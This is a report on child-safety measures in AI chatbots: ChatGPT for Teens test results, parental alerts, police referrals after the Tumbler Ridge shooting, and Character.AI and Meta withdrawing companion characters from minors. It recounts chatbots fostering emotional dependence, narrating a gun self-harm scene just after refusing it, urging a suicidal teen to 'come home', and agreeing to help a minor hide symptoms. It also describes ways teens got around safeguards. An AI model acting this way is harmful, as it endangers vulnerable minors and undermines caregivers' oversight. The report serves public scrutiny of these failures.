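The Institute set a threshold of 95% for the five harms it considers most severe. ChatGPT fell short on three of them: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs that reflect psychosis or mania. On suicide and self-harm, it gave some crisis resource 88% of the time in both rounds, but it gave a helpline less often in the second, down from 88% to 77%. On depression, the helpline rate fell from 63% to 3%. Replies about substance use improved, with the rate rising from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in 27 of 30 conversations about ADHD where the experts saw no need for one.

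Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. ChatGPT refused to help one supposed 13-year-old hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother, and repeatedly told her to see a pediatrician. But its replies, though about half as long as before, had become harder to read, going from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% contained one.

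In one conversation, a tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it all. ChatGPT replied that it had deleted the disclosures from its memory, but it also recommended talking to an adult. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT should not help minors hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver.

The Institute acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of the teenage version's new settings on ChatGPT's behaviour from the effect of a different model. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, during the first round of testing, and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the second.

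OpenAI's own tests make it plausible that the model is part of the explanation. On OpenAI's main health test, the new GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. In simulated self-harm conversations, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies followed policy, compared with 96.7% for the previous default model, although OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in live trials. Running the same prompts on teenage and adult accounts on the same days would have tested the settings better.

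The Institute also did not measure how much its reviewers agreed, and it tested only in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its prompts were not a sample of real conversations, so the result doesn't mean that ChatGPT misses one in four real teenagers in crisis. OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in helplines displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both findings could be right. If OpenAI counted the helplines shown, the increase may only mean that more teenagers raised these subjects, or that OpenAI had identified more accounts as belonging to teenagers.

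### Alerts to parents

To find out what triggers an alert, the Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent. Testers played four teenagers who spoke explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, but the Institute received no alerts.

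Two long-running accounts did produce alerts. Before the launch, an account registered to a 13-year-old produced two alerts over several weeks and 990 prompts. They arrived three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, a similar account produced two in 450 prompts, both within an hour of testing on the subject. None of the later conversations on these subjects produced another alert. The two alerts after the launch did not give the time of the conversation, which would make it harder for a parent to know what to do.

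The Institute inferred that alerts depend more on a build-up of worrying conversations than on how serious any one of them is. If that's right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months could mention suicide for the first time without their parents getting an alert.

OpenAI has a strong objection to this part of the test. Parents can receive alerts only after the accounts have been linked for about three hours, and the company argues that much of the testing had finished by then. The Institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it stood by its interpretation. Results from the accounts linked for less than three hours don't show how sensitive the alerts are. Results from the others still count against OpenAI, but the Institute does not say how many of these accounts there were, and there may have been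 only a few.

The theory about account history is also weakly supported. The accounts that produced alerts after the launch were paid, while the new accounts were free, so history was not the only difference between them. One of those alerts dates from 28 August, three days after the second round began, which is too soon for weeks of history to have built up unless the account was already in use.

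Even if OpenAI is right, the delay is a problem for families. A parent who links accounts because they are worried about their child that night may get no alerts for the first three hours. OpenAI explained this on its help pages only after the Institute's review. It also took until 10 September to start the alerts about eating disorders that it had announced on 18 August.

Teenagers without a linked parent get no parental alerts. Before the test, Torney and Radesky warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that most families don't benefit from parental controls because they don't understand or adopt them.

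### Teenagers with adult accounts

The Institute also tested what happens when a child signs up as an adult. Its testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days, using accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They asked about puberty, middle-school homework and locker combinations, and some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies and stated the age correctly, but it never moved any of the accounts to the teenage version.

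OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately uses several signals instead of relying on what a user says, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. The test lasted only one week, so the accounts might still have been moved later. But it shows that a child with a false birth date can spend at least a week outside ChatGPT for Teens, with only the weaker protections that OpenAI says apply in the meantime.

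That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer version when in doubt. A user who claims to be 13 on an account registered to a 19-year-old is surely a doubtful case. OpenAI could apply the teenage version while it gathers more signals, though this would restrict the occasional adult who was joking or writing dialogue. Replies that mention a child's age may also mislead parents into thinking the teenage protections are on.

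### Protections that held, and ways around them

ChatGPT refused every direct request for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. It generally withheld self-harm methods and plans for restricting food, and the helplines it gave were current. When testers described a risk from someone else, such as a stranger online or an aggressive brother, it reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult.

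Testers could get around the rules more easily with indirect requests. ChatGPT refused a tester who wanted to kiss it, but played along when asked whether it was cheating on them. It also refused to act out a scene for one tester in which someone threatened herself with a gun, then began narrating the scene in the next sentence.

The rule against acting like a friend had little visible effect. The Institute ran 168 prompts about relationships and development on accounts for both ages, and most replies were essentially the same before and after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Some of the other examples are milder. The Institute objects to "I'm glad you told me" because the phrase implies feelings, but a kind adult would probably say the same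 to a teenager in trouble.

The limits on time and homework varied in strength. Quiet Hours blocked ChatGPT as promised, unless the teenager changed their device's time zone. Study Hours added "@study" to the start of each message, but a teenager could delete it to get ordinary answers. OpenAI says it made Study Hours flexible on purpose after consulting teenagers and education experts. Break reminders appeared twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions that testers split across several chats, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of a chat rather than the time a teenager spends in the app.

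### OpenAI's own under-18 scores

OpenAI first published separate tests for under-18s in August 2026, with GPT-5.6. The scores measure how often the models' replies met OpenAI's standards for teenagers in difficult cases, many adapted from real conversations.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
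| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |

OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences between the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models on these tests. Even a 17-point rise on eating disorders was not significant, which suggests a fairly small set of test cases. With GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI built under-18 safety into the later stage of training. It reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

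OpenAI and the Institute measured different things, which explains some of the apparent conflict between their results. OpenAI's 98.7% on self-harm mainly measures how often ChatGPT avoids replies that could put a teenager at greater risk, while the Institute's 88% is the share of replies that gave a crisis resource. A reply that refuses to describe a method and expresses concern, but gives no crisis resource, could pass OpenAI's test and fail the Institute's. The two largely agree that ChatGPT seldom gives teenagers dangerous instructions.

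They disagree more about emotional reliance. OpenAI's score of 92.1% suggests that the model usually follows the rules, while the Institute found friend-like language throughout its tests. This is probably partly because they apply different standards. OpenAI's training aims to stop the model from presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships, and a chatty reply about its favourite colour might not count as doing so.

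OpenAI's scores also cover only what the model writes, not whether alerts reach parents or how many children are treated as adults. The Institute's most worrying findings concern those two parts of the product, but it also has the least evidence about them. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing how often it sends alerts, how long they take, and how many minors and adults its age prediction puts in the wrong version of ChatGPT.

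## Violent users and when to call the police

OpenAI may alert a parent when it detects that a teenager is in acute distress, and the police when a user seems likely to hurt someone else. In June 2025 it banned a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, after detecting signs of violence in her chats, but it did not report her. Eight months later she killed eight people. Since the ban, OpenAI has loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police and made ChatGPT more cautious about violence. It made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but it has published too little for outsiders to judge how well it chooses them.

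### The Tumbler Ridge case

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse of ChatGPT had flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police, and OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026. She wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time.

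The parties dispute who made that decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that some safety staff wanted to alert the police (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the shooting, alleges in a separate suit that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation. OpenAI denies this motive and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved (EconoTimes, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the reviewers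 recognised the danger, and the fault lay with the threshold or with the people who applied it.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She injured about 25 other people before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and told the police about it. OpenAI's existing system for finding banned users who return had not stopped her from using it. It is still unclear whether the company's monitoring ever flagged the second account. Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who reviewed much of her chat history, told Vennavally-Rao that OpenAI had declined to answer any of his questions.

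The ban therefore achieved little, because the user learned that OpenAI had noticed her but could still open a new account. Returning users are hard to catch because a new email address is free. A company can also compare devices, phone numbers or payment cards, but people can change these, and the company could mistake an innocent sibling who shares the family computer for the banned user.

### The old and new tests for a referral

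OpenAI described its earlier rule in August 2025, two months after the ban. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* explains that OpenAI's systems flagged conversations in which someone seemed to be planning to harm others. A human reviewer could then report the user to the police if the threat was imminent.

OpenAI's earlier test for contacting police required a credible and imminent risk, and the company apparently looked for a stated target, means and time. Someone could write for weeks about wanting to shoot people without meeting that test. The revised test still requires a credible and imminent risk, but reviewers can now find one even if the user never mentions a target, means or time. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the revised test, OpenAI would have told police about the account it banned in June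 2025.

The new test is more sensible, since a person planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot the date and place. It is also vaguer, because without a date a reviewer has to judge whether violence is imminent from signs such as a change in tone or a growing preoccupation, and careful reviewers could easily disagree.

O'Leary wrote that the work with experts on the new criteria took place "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may well have changed the test before the shooting. If it had then rechecked the accounts it had banned for violence under the old test, it might have reported this one in time. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account "if it were discovered today", which suggests that it applied the new test only to new cases. Rechecking old bans would probably have taken fairly little work, because reviewers had already read those conversations.

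### What OpenAI promised Canada

O'Leary's letter followed a meeting where Canadian ministers pressed OpenAI for changes. She made four main commitments, and most of the evidence that the company has kept them comes from the company itself.

| Commitment, February 2026 | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the referral criteria with Canadian officials and experts, and work on transparency about referrals | A public description of the process in April and a worldwide total for one quarter in October |
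| Set up direct contacts with Canadian police | OpenAI said by April that it had done so |
| Direct users to help in their own country or region | OpenAI says ChatGPT shows local crisis resources |
| Get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds for automated detection | OpenAI says detection has improved, but has given no figures |

In April, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reported the new police contacts and an apology from Altman, who wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

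The police contacts were the easiest promise to keep, but they would have made no difference in June 2025, because OpenAI had decided not to call the police. Better detection of returning users matters more and is much harder to verify, because even if OpenAI published how many it catches, it could not count the ones it misses.

### From a flagged message to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in late April, describes the process. Automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, scan what users write and how they behave. When a tool flags a conversation or account, a trained reviewer reads the messages in context and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or pass it on for closer review. If OpenAI bans the user, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop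 them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

OpenAI staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply and rate the risk against set criteria. If they conclude that the risk to others is imminent and credible, OpenAI notifies the police. It does not report most bans for violence to the police.

OpenAI needs human reviewers because people write about violence for many reasons. They ask about the news, write thrillers, or say in anger that they could kill their boss. Attackers are so rare that even an excellent classifier will mostly flag people like these. The following figures are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI.

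Suppose ChatGPT has 500 million users and 500 of them, one in a million, are planning an attack. A classifier detects 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers then check the flagged users. Under a strict test, they refer half of the attackers and one in 1,000 of the harmless users to the police. Under a looser test, they refer 90% of the attackers and one in 100 of the harmless users.

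| Illustrative figures | Planning an attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 500 | 499,999,500 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 495 | About 500,000 |
| Referred under the strict test | About 248 | About 500 |
| Referred under the looser test | About 446 | About 5,000 |

Only about one in 1,000 flagged users is an attacker, even though this classifier is probably far better than any real one. At ten minutes per case, reviewing everyone flagged would take about 2,000 people a full working week.

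The looser test catches about 198 more attackers and sends the police to about 4,500 more harmless people, or about 23 for each extra attacker. Many would accept that ratio. But if only 50 users were planning an attack, the same tests would send the police to about 230 harmless people for each extra attacker. Nobody knows how many users are planning an attack, but the number could well be below 50.

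OpenAI's actual total for the third quarter of 2026 was just over 200, much smaller than either total in the example. Its reviewers may be stricter than those in the example, its classifiers may flag less, or fewer users may be dangerous. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company did not break the number down by place or outcome and gave no figure from an earlier quarter for comparison.

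OpenAI is more open about requests from the authorities. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, it received 10 and disclosed data in one case. On these figures, OpenAI makes referrals to the police much more often than it receives emergency requests from the authorities. However, its published total for referrals does not show how many led the police to a real threat.

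### The case for and against a low threshold

The argument for reporting more people is that a missed attacker can kill many people, while an unnecessary police visit is usually only unpleasant. In its lawsuit, British Columbia argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The police would have had eight months to act, but they might not have been able to do much with a report of violent messages that mentioned no target or date.

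Reporting is more useful when the police can combine the messages with what they already know. OpenAI sees only what a user types, but the police may have a complaint from a school or a record of a gun in the house, and either could make a worrying chat much more significant. This seems a better argument for a low threshold for reporting than the hope that one call will resolve the case.

The most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy. OpenAI has to scan everyone's conversations to find a few attackers and let its staff read the ones it flags, nearly all of them written by harmless people. In *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, a lawyer's commentary on the Tumbler Ridge case, Lee (2026) warns that chats are company records, which courts can demand and the company can choose to disclose. A lower threshold for calling the police would lead to more disclosures without a court order.

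Much of the harm from mistaken police referrals would also fall on people who are already unwell. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have unwanted thoughts about hurting a relative, be horrified by them, and ask ChatGPT what is wrong. Out of context, that message can look like a threat. The right response is to reassure the person and suggest a therapist. Sending armed officers could frighten or even endanger them. If users come to expect police visits, some will stop telling ChatGPT about these thoughts, and it will not be able to direct them to help.

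OpenAI accepted a similar argument when it decided not to report self-harm. But some people are a danger both to themselves and to others. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed herself. When OpenAI described its earlier rule in August 2025, the news coverage included a murder-suicide in Connecticut. A reviewer who treats suicidal messages as private may have to decide whether the sender is also a threat to their own family.

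OpenAI was probably right to stop requiring a stated target and time before referring a user to the police. Whether it should lower its threshold further depends on how often referrals prevent violence and how often they harm the people reported, and OpenAI hasn't published figures on either. In April it also said it would soon offer a milder step than calling the police, by letting adults name a trusted contact it could notify if the user seemed to need support. That could help someone who is struggling, but it is a poor substitute for the police when the danger is immediate or the contact might be the target.

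The threshold also matters beyond one company, because a user banned from ChatGPT can open an account with a competitor the same day, and the competitor may not know about the ban. In her letter, O'Leary offered to help bring the industry together to develop best practices for referrals, which suggests that chatbot companies did not yet have a common standard.

### New limits on violent conversations

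OpenAI has also changed what ChatGPT does before a case reaches the police. The safety summaries it described in May 2026 also cover harm to others, so ChatGPT can take into account threats a user made earlier. The summaries presumably stay with the account, so a banned user who opens a new account would start without them.

On 30 October OpenAI announced broader measures, due to start rolling out within weeks. Constantin (2026) explains in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators. It will not reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Users can still ask how attacks affected victims and how to recognise warning signs.

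These limits apply whatever reason the user gives, so a cover story like the one OpenAI attributes to Adam Raine should not get around them. But a historian or a crime reporter will get the same thin answer as everyone else. Both they and attackers can find the details elsewhere, so the rule will probably do more to stop ChatGPT from feeding an obsession than to keep information secret.

When a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with any information they could misuse. For teenagers, it will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems even when nothing suggests violent intent. This rule will frustrate a 16-year-old who hunts with their family. It also works only if OpenAI recognises the user as a teenager, which it failed to do when testers on adult accounts said they were 13. The rule would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge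 shooter on the day of the attack, because she was 18.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. After several such chats, OpenAI may pause the account. Unlike a banned user, a paused user can expect to get the account back, so they have less reason to open another, and OpenAI keeps the history that might show the risk growing.

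Ending the chat is harder to judge. It gives the user fewer chances to find a request that ChatGPT will accept, but it also stops ChatGPT from calming them down or urging them to get help. The effect will depend largely on what ChatGPT writes in its last message.

Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI did not define the warning signs or give the number of chats ended or accounts banned. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027 and to update it every six months. It has promised to include relevant data and anonymised examples. Figures on what the police found after each referral would be the most useful thing to include.

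### British Columbia's lawsuit and the privacy order

British Columbia sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. Its case centres on the company's failure to notify the police. Victims and their families had already filed dozens of claims in California. The US states that sued in October mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers.

OpenAI first argued that the families' cases belonged in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental-health care, gun regulation and schools. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, answers that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report the shooter.

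In early December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that OpenAI contrasted itself with a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI has used a similar defence in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In that suit it also says it could not have known what the shooter planned.

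A therapist knows the patient and is trained to assess them, while OpenAI handles messages from hundreds of millions of strangers. That difference matters less in the Tumbler Ridge case, because OpenAI's staff had already singled out the user and considered whether to report her.

OpenAI also says that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff. That may help it in court, although its revised test no longer requires a named target. The two positions are compatible, since a company can do more than the law requires. If the court finds no duty, OpenAI will remain largely free to raise its threshold again. If the court finds one, chatbot companies may report many more harmless people to protect themselves from lawsuits.

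The plaintiffs also blame ChatGPT's replies. Stacey alleges that it kept engaging with violent planning on the shooter's second account. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The refusals show that the model's training often worked. But so many refusals to one person are also a strong warning sign, and software can easily count them. If many of them came from the second account, OpenAI will have to explain why it discovered that account only after the shooting.

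The public may soon be able to check some of this. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered the chats made public but allowed redactions of specific guidance on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had wanted to keep the chats sealed, citing the police investigation and a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. The court plans to hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027.

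British Columbia's privacy commissioner also asked OpenAI in February for its policies, its practices and its applications' exchanges with the shooter, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI did not comply. The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI is now challenging that order in the province's Supreme Court.

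The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies and whether those replies could influence a user's behaviour. The California ruling may give the commissioner's office many of the conversations it asked for, but it does not settle whether the office will get OpenAI's internal policies.

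## Character chatbots withdrawn from minors

OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT under stricter rules, but two companies whose chatbots play characters eventually went further. Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional people, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026, Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters, at least temporarily. Both companies had first tried to make the conversations safer. Meanwhile, a Florida court had allowed a bereaved mother to sue over the design of Character.AI's app, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots.

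### What companion chatbots are for

Companies design companion chatbots to act as a friend, partner or fictional character over many conversations. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a tax form usually just wants an answer, but people use companion apps for the conversation itself. Character.AI users can choose a ready-made character or create one by writing a name, a description and a definition. They can also write a persona for themselves, which affects how the characters treat them.

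Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months on the app, alleges that its human manner is a defect. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an early ruling in her case by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, describes her allegations that characters stutter, write "Uhm", show a typing indicator, and often insist that they are real people. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". OpenAI uses notes from earlier chats to detect danger, but on a companion app, memory also makes it easier for users to feel known.

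A filter that checks one reply at a time works best on harm that a single reply can contain, such as instructions for self-harm, and does much less to prevent attachment. Suppose a teenager receives 100 replies a day for ten months, or about 30,000, and one in 1,000 breaks a content rule. A perfect filter would remove 30 and leave the 29,970 friendly, permitted replies that build the attachment. Role-play makes filtering harder, because a line that would be alarming in real life may be ordinary in a story, or vice versa.

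### Garcia's lawsuit and the first safeguards

Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died in February 2024. In October 2024, his mother sued Character Technologies, which runs the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, where both founders had previously worked.

Garcia alleges that her son talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, that some of the chats were sexual, and that he came to believe he was in love with one character. He became withdrawn, left his basketball team and did worse at school. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In his last exchange, he asked the character what would happen if he came home to it right then, and it urged him to come.

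That last reply doesn't mention suicide and would be unremarkable in a love story. If Garcia's account is right, the reply was dangerous because of who was reading it and what the earlier months had led him to believe. A classifier given only that reply would have been unlikely to block it.

After the lawsuit, Character.AI introduced a separate model for under-18s, meant to reduce sensitive and romantic content. The company also added warnings that characters are not real people and a notice after an hour's use. In 2025 it began sending parents weekly reports on how much time a teenager spent on the app and with which characters. The reports did not include what the teenager wrote.

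The warnings were probably the weakest of these measures, since people can become attached to characters they know are fictional. The teen model could reduce explicit content but had the same limits as other filters. The reports seem more useful, because a family could learn about the attachment from them. Sewell's therapist might have seen the problem differently with such a report.

Characters written by users were another difficulty, since anyone can create one on Character.AI, as the Australian online safety regulator eSafety points out. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Futurism's reporter recalls finding many characters devoted to suicide soon after Garcia sued. Their descriptions often promised expertise in suicide prevention, but the chats romanticised suicide, and one character discouraged the tester from contacting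 a hotline. The company was only starting to make changes then, so these chats are poor evidence about the later safeguards. They do show why someone has to test how a character behaves as well as check its description.

### The end of open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025, while several more families were suing it, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. The company first limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce the limit over the following weeks, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

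Character.AI offered teenagers tools to make videos, stories and streams with characters in place of chat. According to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*, they could also still generate images, within safety limits, and reread their old chats. They could no longer have private conversations in which a character would respond to anything they confided. The ban depends on judging a user's age and, like Bing's five-turn cap, doesn't require judging whether a particular reply is harmful.

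Character.AI combined its own model for estimating users' ages with outside tools such as Persona, which ChatGPT also uses. EMARKETER reports that Character.AI initially estimated age partly from the type of character a user chose. This signal is weak on its own, like many of those ChatGPT uses. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks the day after the announcement, though child-safety advocates praised the ban.

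Mistakes about a user's age have larger consequences on Character.AI than on ChatGPT. An adult mistaken for a teenager loses the app's main feature until they prove their age, while a teenager mistaken for an adult can have the conversations that the company decided teenagers should not have.

There is little outside evidence on how many minors registered as adults. Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, about a tenth of them registered to minors, but that share excludes minors who registered as adults. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that in October 2026, almost a year after the ban, a coalition of state attorneys general told a court that the company still had "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". They wanted any buyer to deal with child safety and age checks.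 Their notice suggests that the ban had not satisfied them, although it is a legal document and not a test of the app.

### Meta's AI characters

Meta offers AI characters in apps such as Instagram, alongside a general assistant called Meta AI. In August 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta rules for what its chatbots could write. In a letter quoted by PPC Land, US attorneys general complained that the rules allowed assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages.

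Garcia accuses Character.AI of failing to prevent harmful conversations. Meta's problem was more basic because its written standard allowed them. A classifier that perfectly enforced Meta's rules would have let the romantic replies through, and a model trained on those rules would have passed its tests.

Authorities reacted within days. PPC Land reports that Brazil gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas, and that Texas began investigating both Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly posed as mental-health services. Later that month, Meta announced that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance with teenagers. It also restricted which characters teenagers could use.

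In October 2025 Meta previewed controls that would let parents switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, but it suspended teenagers' access to the characters before those controls were ready. Reuters' *Meta halts teens' access to AI characters globally* (2026) reports that the pause, announced on 23 January, covered all of Meta's apps worldwide and would last until it had built a new version with parental controls. The pause applied to users who had given a minor's birth date and to those Meta's age prediction identified as probable teenagers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Meta announced it a week before it was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children from its apps, so product development may not have been the only reason for the timing.

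Teenagers kept access to the Meta AI assistant, and Meta's later safeguards have focused on it. In July 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta would alert parents when their children discussed suicide or self-harm with its AI tools. In October, Meta extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). Parents can see which topics a teenager raised in the past seven days but not the conversations. They can also choose a setting stricter than the standard one for users aged 13 and over.

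Meta's distinction between characters and an assistant is sensible, because a character gives the user a personality to become attached to. But the two overlap. Common Sense Media's testers found friend-like language throughout ChatGPT's replies to teenagers, and a lonely 14-year-old can confide in an assistant too, so supervising the assistant still matters after the characters are gone.

### The case against withdrawal

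Users' attachment to companion chatbots makes both using them and losing them risky. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that some teenagers might harm themselves when Character.AI's ban took effect. Halpern asked the state to issue a public service announcement. The company replied that it had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, was reducing chat time gradually, and had given users lists of mental-health resources and other forums for teenagers.

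A gradual end is clearly better than a sudden one. Halpern's warning is more about how to withdraw a companion than whether to, and it doesn't cover the longer-term loss. A teenager who is bullied at school, or who cannot talk to their parents about being gay, may have found comfort in the characters. A tool for making videos doesn't replace that comfort, and a list of forums helps only if the teenager is willing to talk to strangers.

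Ambrose (2026) wrote *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose argues that blanket bans, age verification and content restrictions have been ineffective on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose recommends parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

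Teenagers may also move to apps with weaker safeguards, since a ban on one service doesn't remove the demand. A small competitor may have no crisis referrals, no parental reports and nobody reading complaints. The harm from the ban depends on how many teenagers switch and how many stop using character chatbots, which is hard to measure because the company can't observe those who switch.

These are good reasons to want something between unrestricted chat and a ban, such as a one-hour daily limit, no romance and a report to parents. Character.AI already had most of the features needed for this, but it would again have relied on filters that work poorly against attachment, in an app built to encourage attachment. The ban was probably the right decision for Character.AI, but the argument for a ban is weaker for a general assistant, which has many uses that don't depend on a relationship.

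### Why the court let Garcia's case continue

The defendants asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit before any evidence was heard. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. On 21 May 2025 the court let nearly all of the suit proceed. It did not decide whether any of the companies caused Sewell's death.

Much of the argument was about whether Character.AI is a product. Under Florida's strict product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Courts generally don't apply this rule to ideas or words, so a reader upset by a novel's story can't sue the publisher for selling a defective book.

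The judge separated the app's design from what its characters wrote. Garcia had complained about sexual replies and remarks about suicide. She had also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, did not let them exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. The judge treated this second group of complaints as claims about design. A Florida court had reasoned similarly about the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. The judge therefore treated Character.AI as a product, but only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app".

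The line between design and content is easier to draw for age checks than for characters' mannerisms. A missing age check is a defect whatever the characters write, but a character's stutter is both a design choice and part of the text the user reads. A jury might have struggled to decide how much of the alleged harm came from the design and how much from the story.

The companies also argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred the claims. The judge agreed that Character Technologies could defend its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold that the model's output was speech, and left that question open for later in the case. The companies had compared the output to video games and social media, which have some protection, without explaining why words assembled by a language model should count as speech.

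Google's position was different because it did not run the app. Under Florida law, a component maker can be held liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm. It can also be held liable if it takes a substantial part in building the component into the finished product, in a way that makes the product defective and causes the harm.

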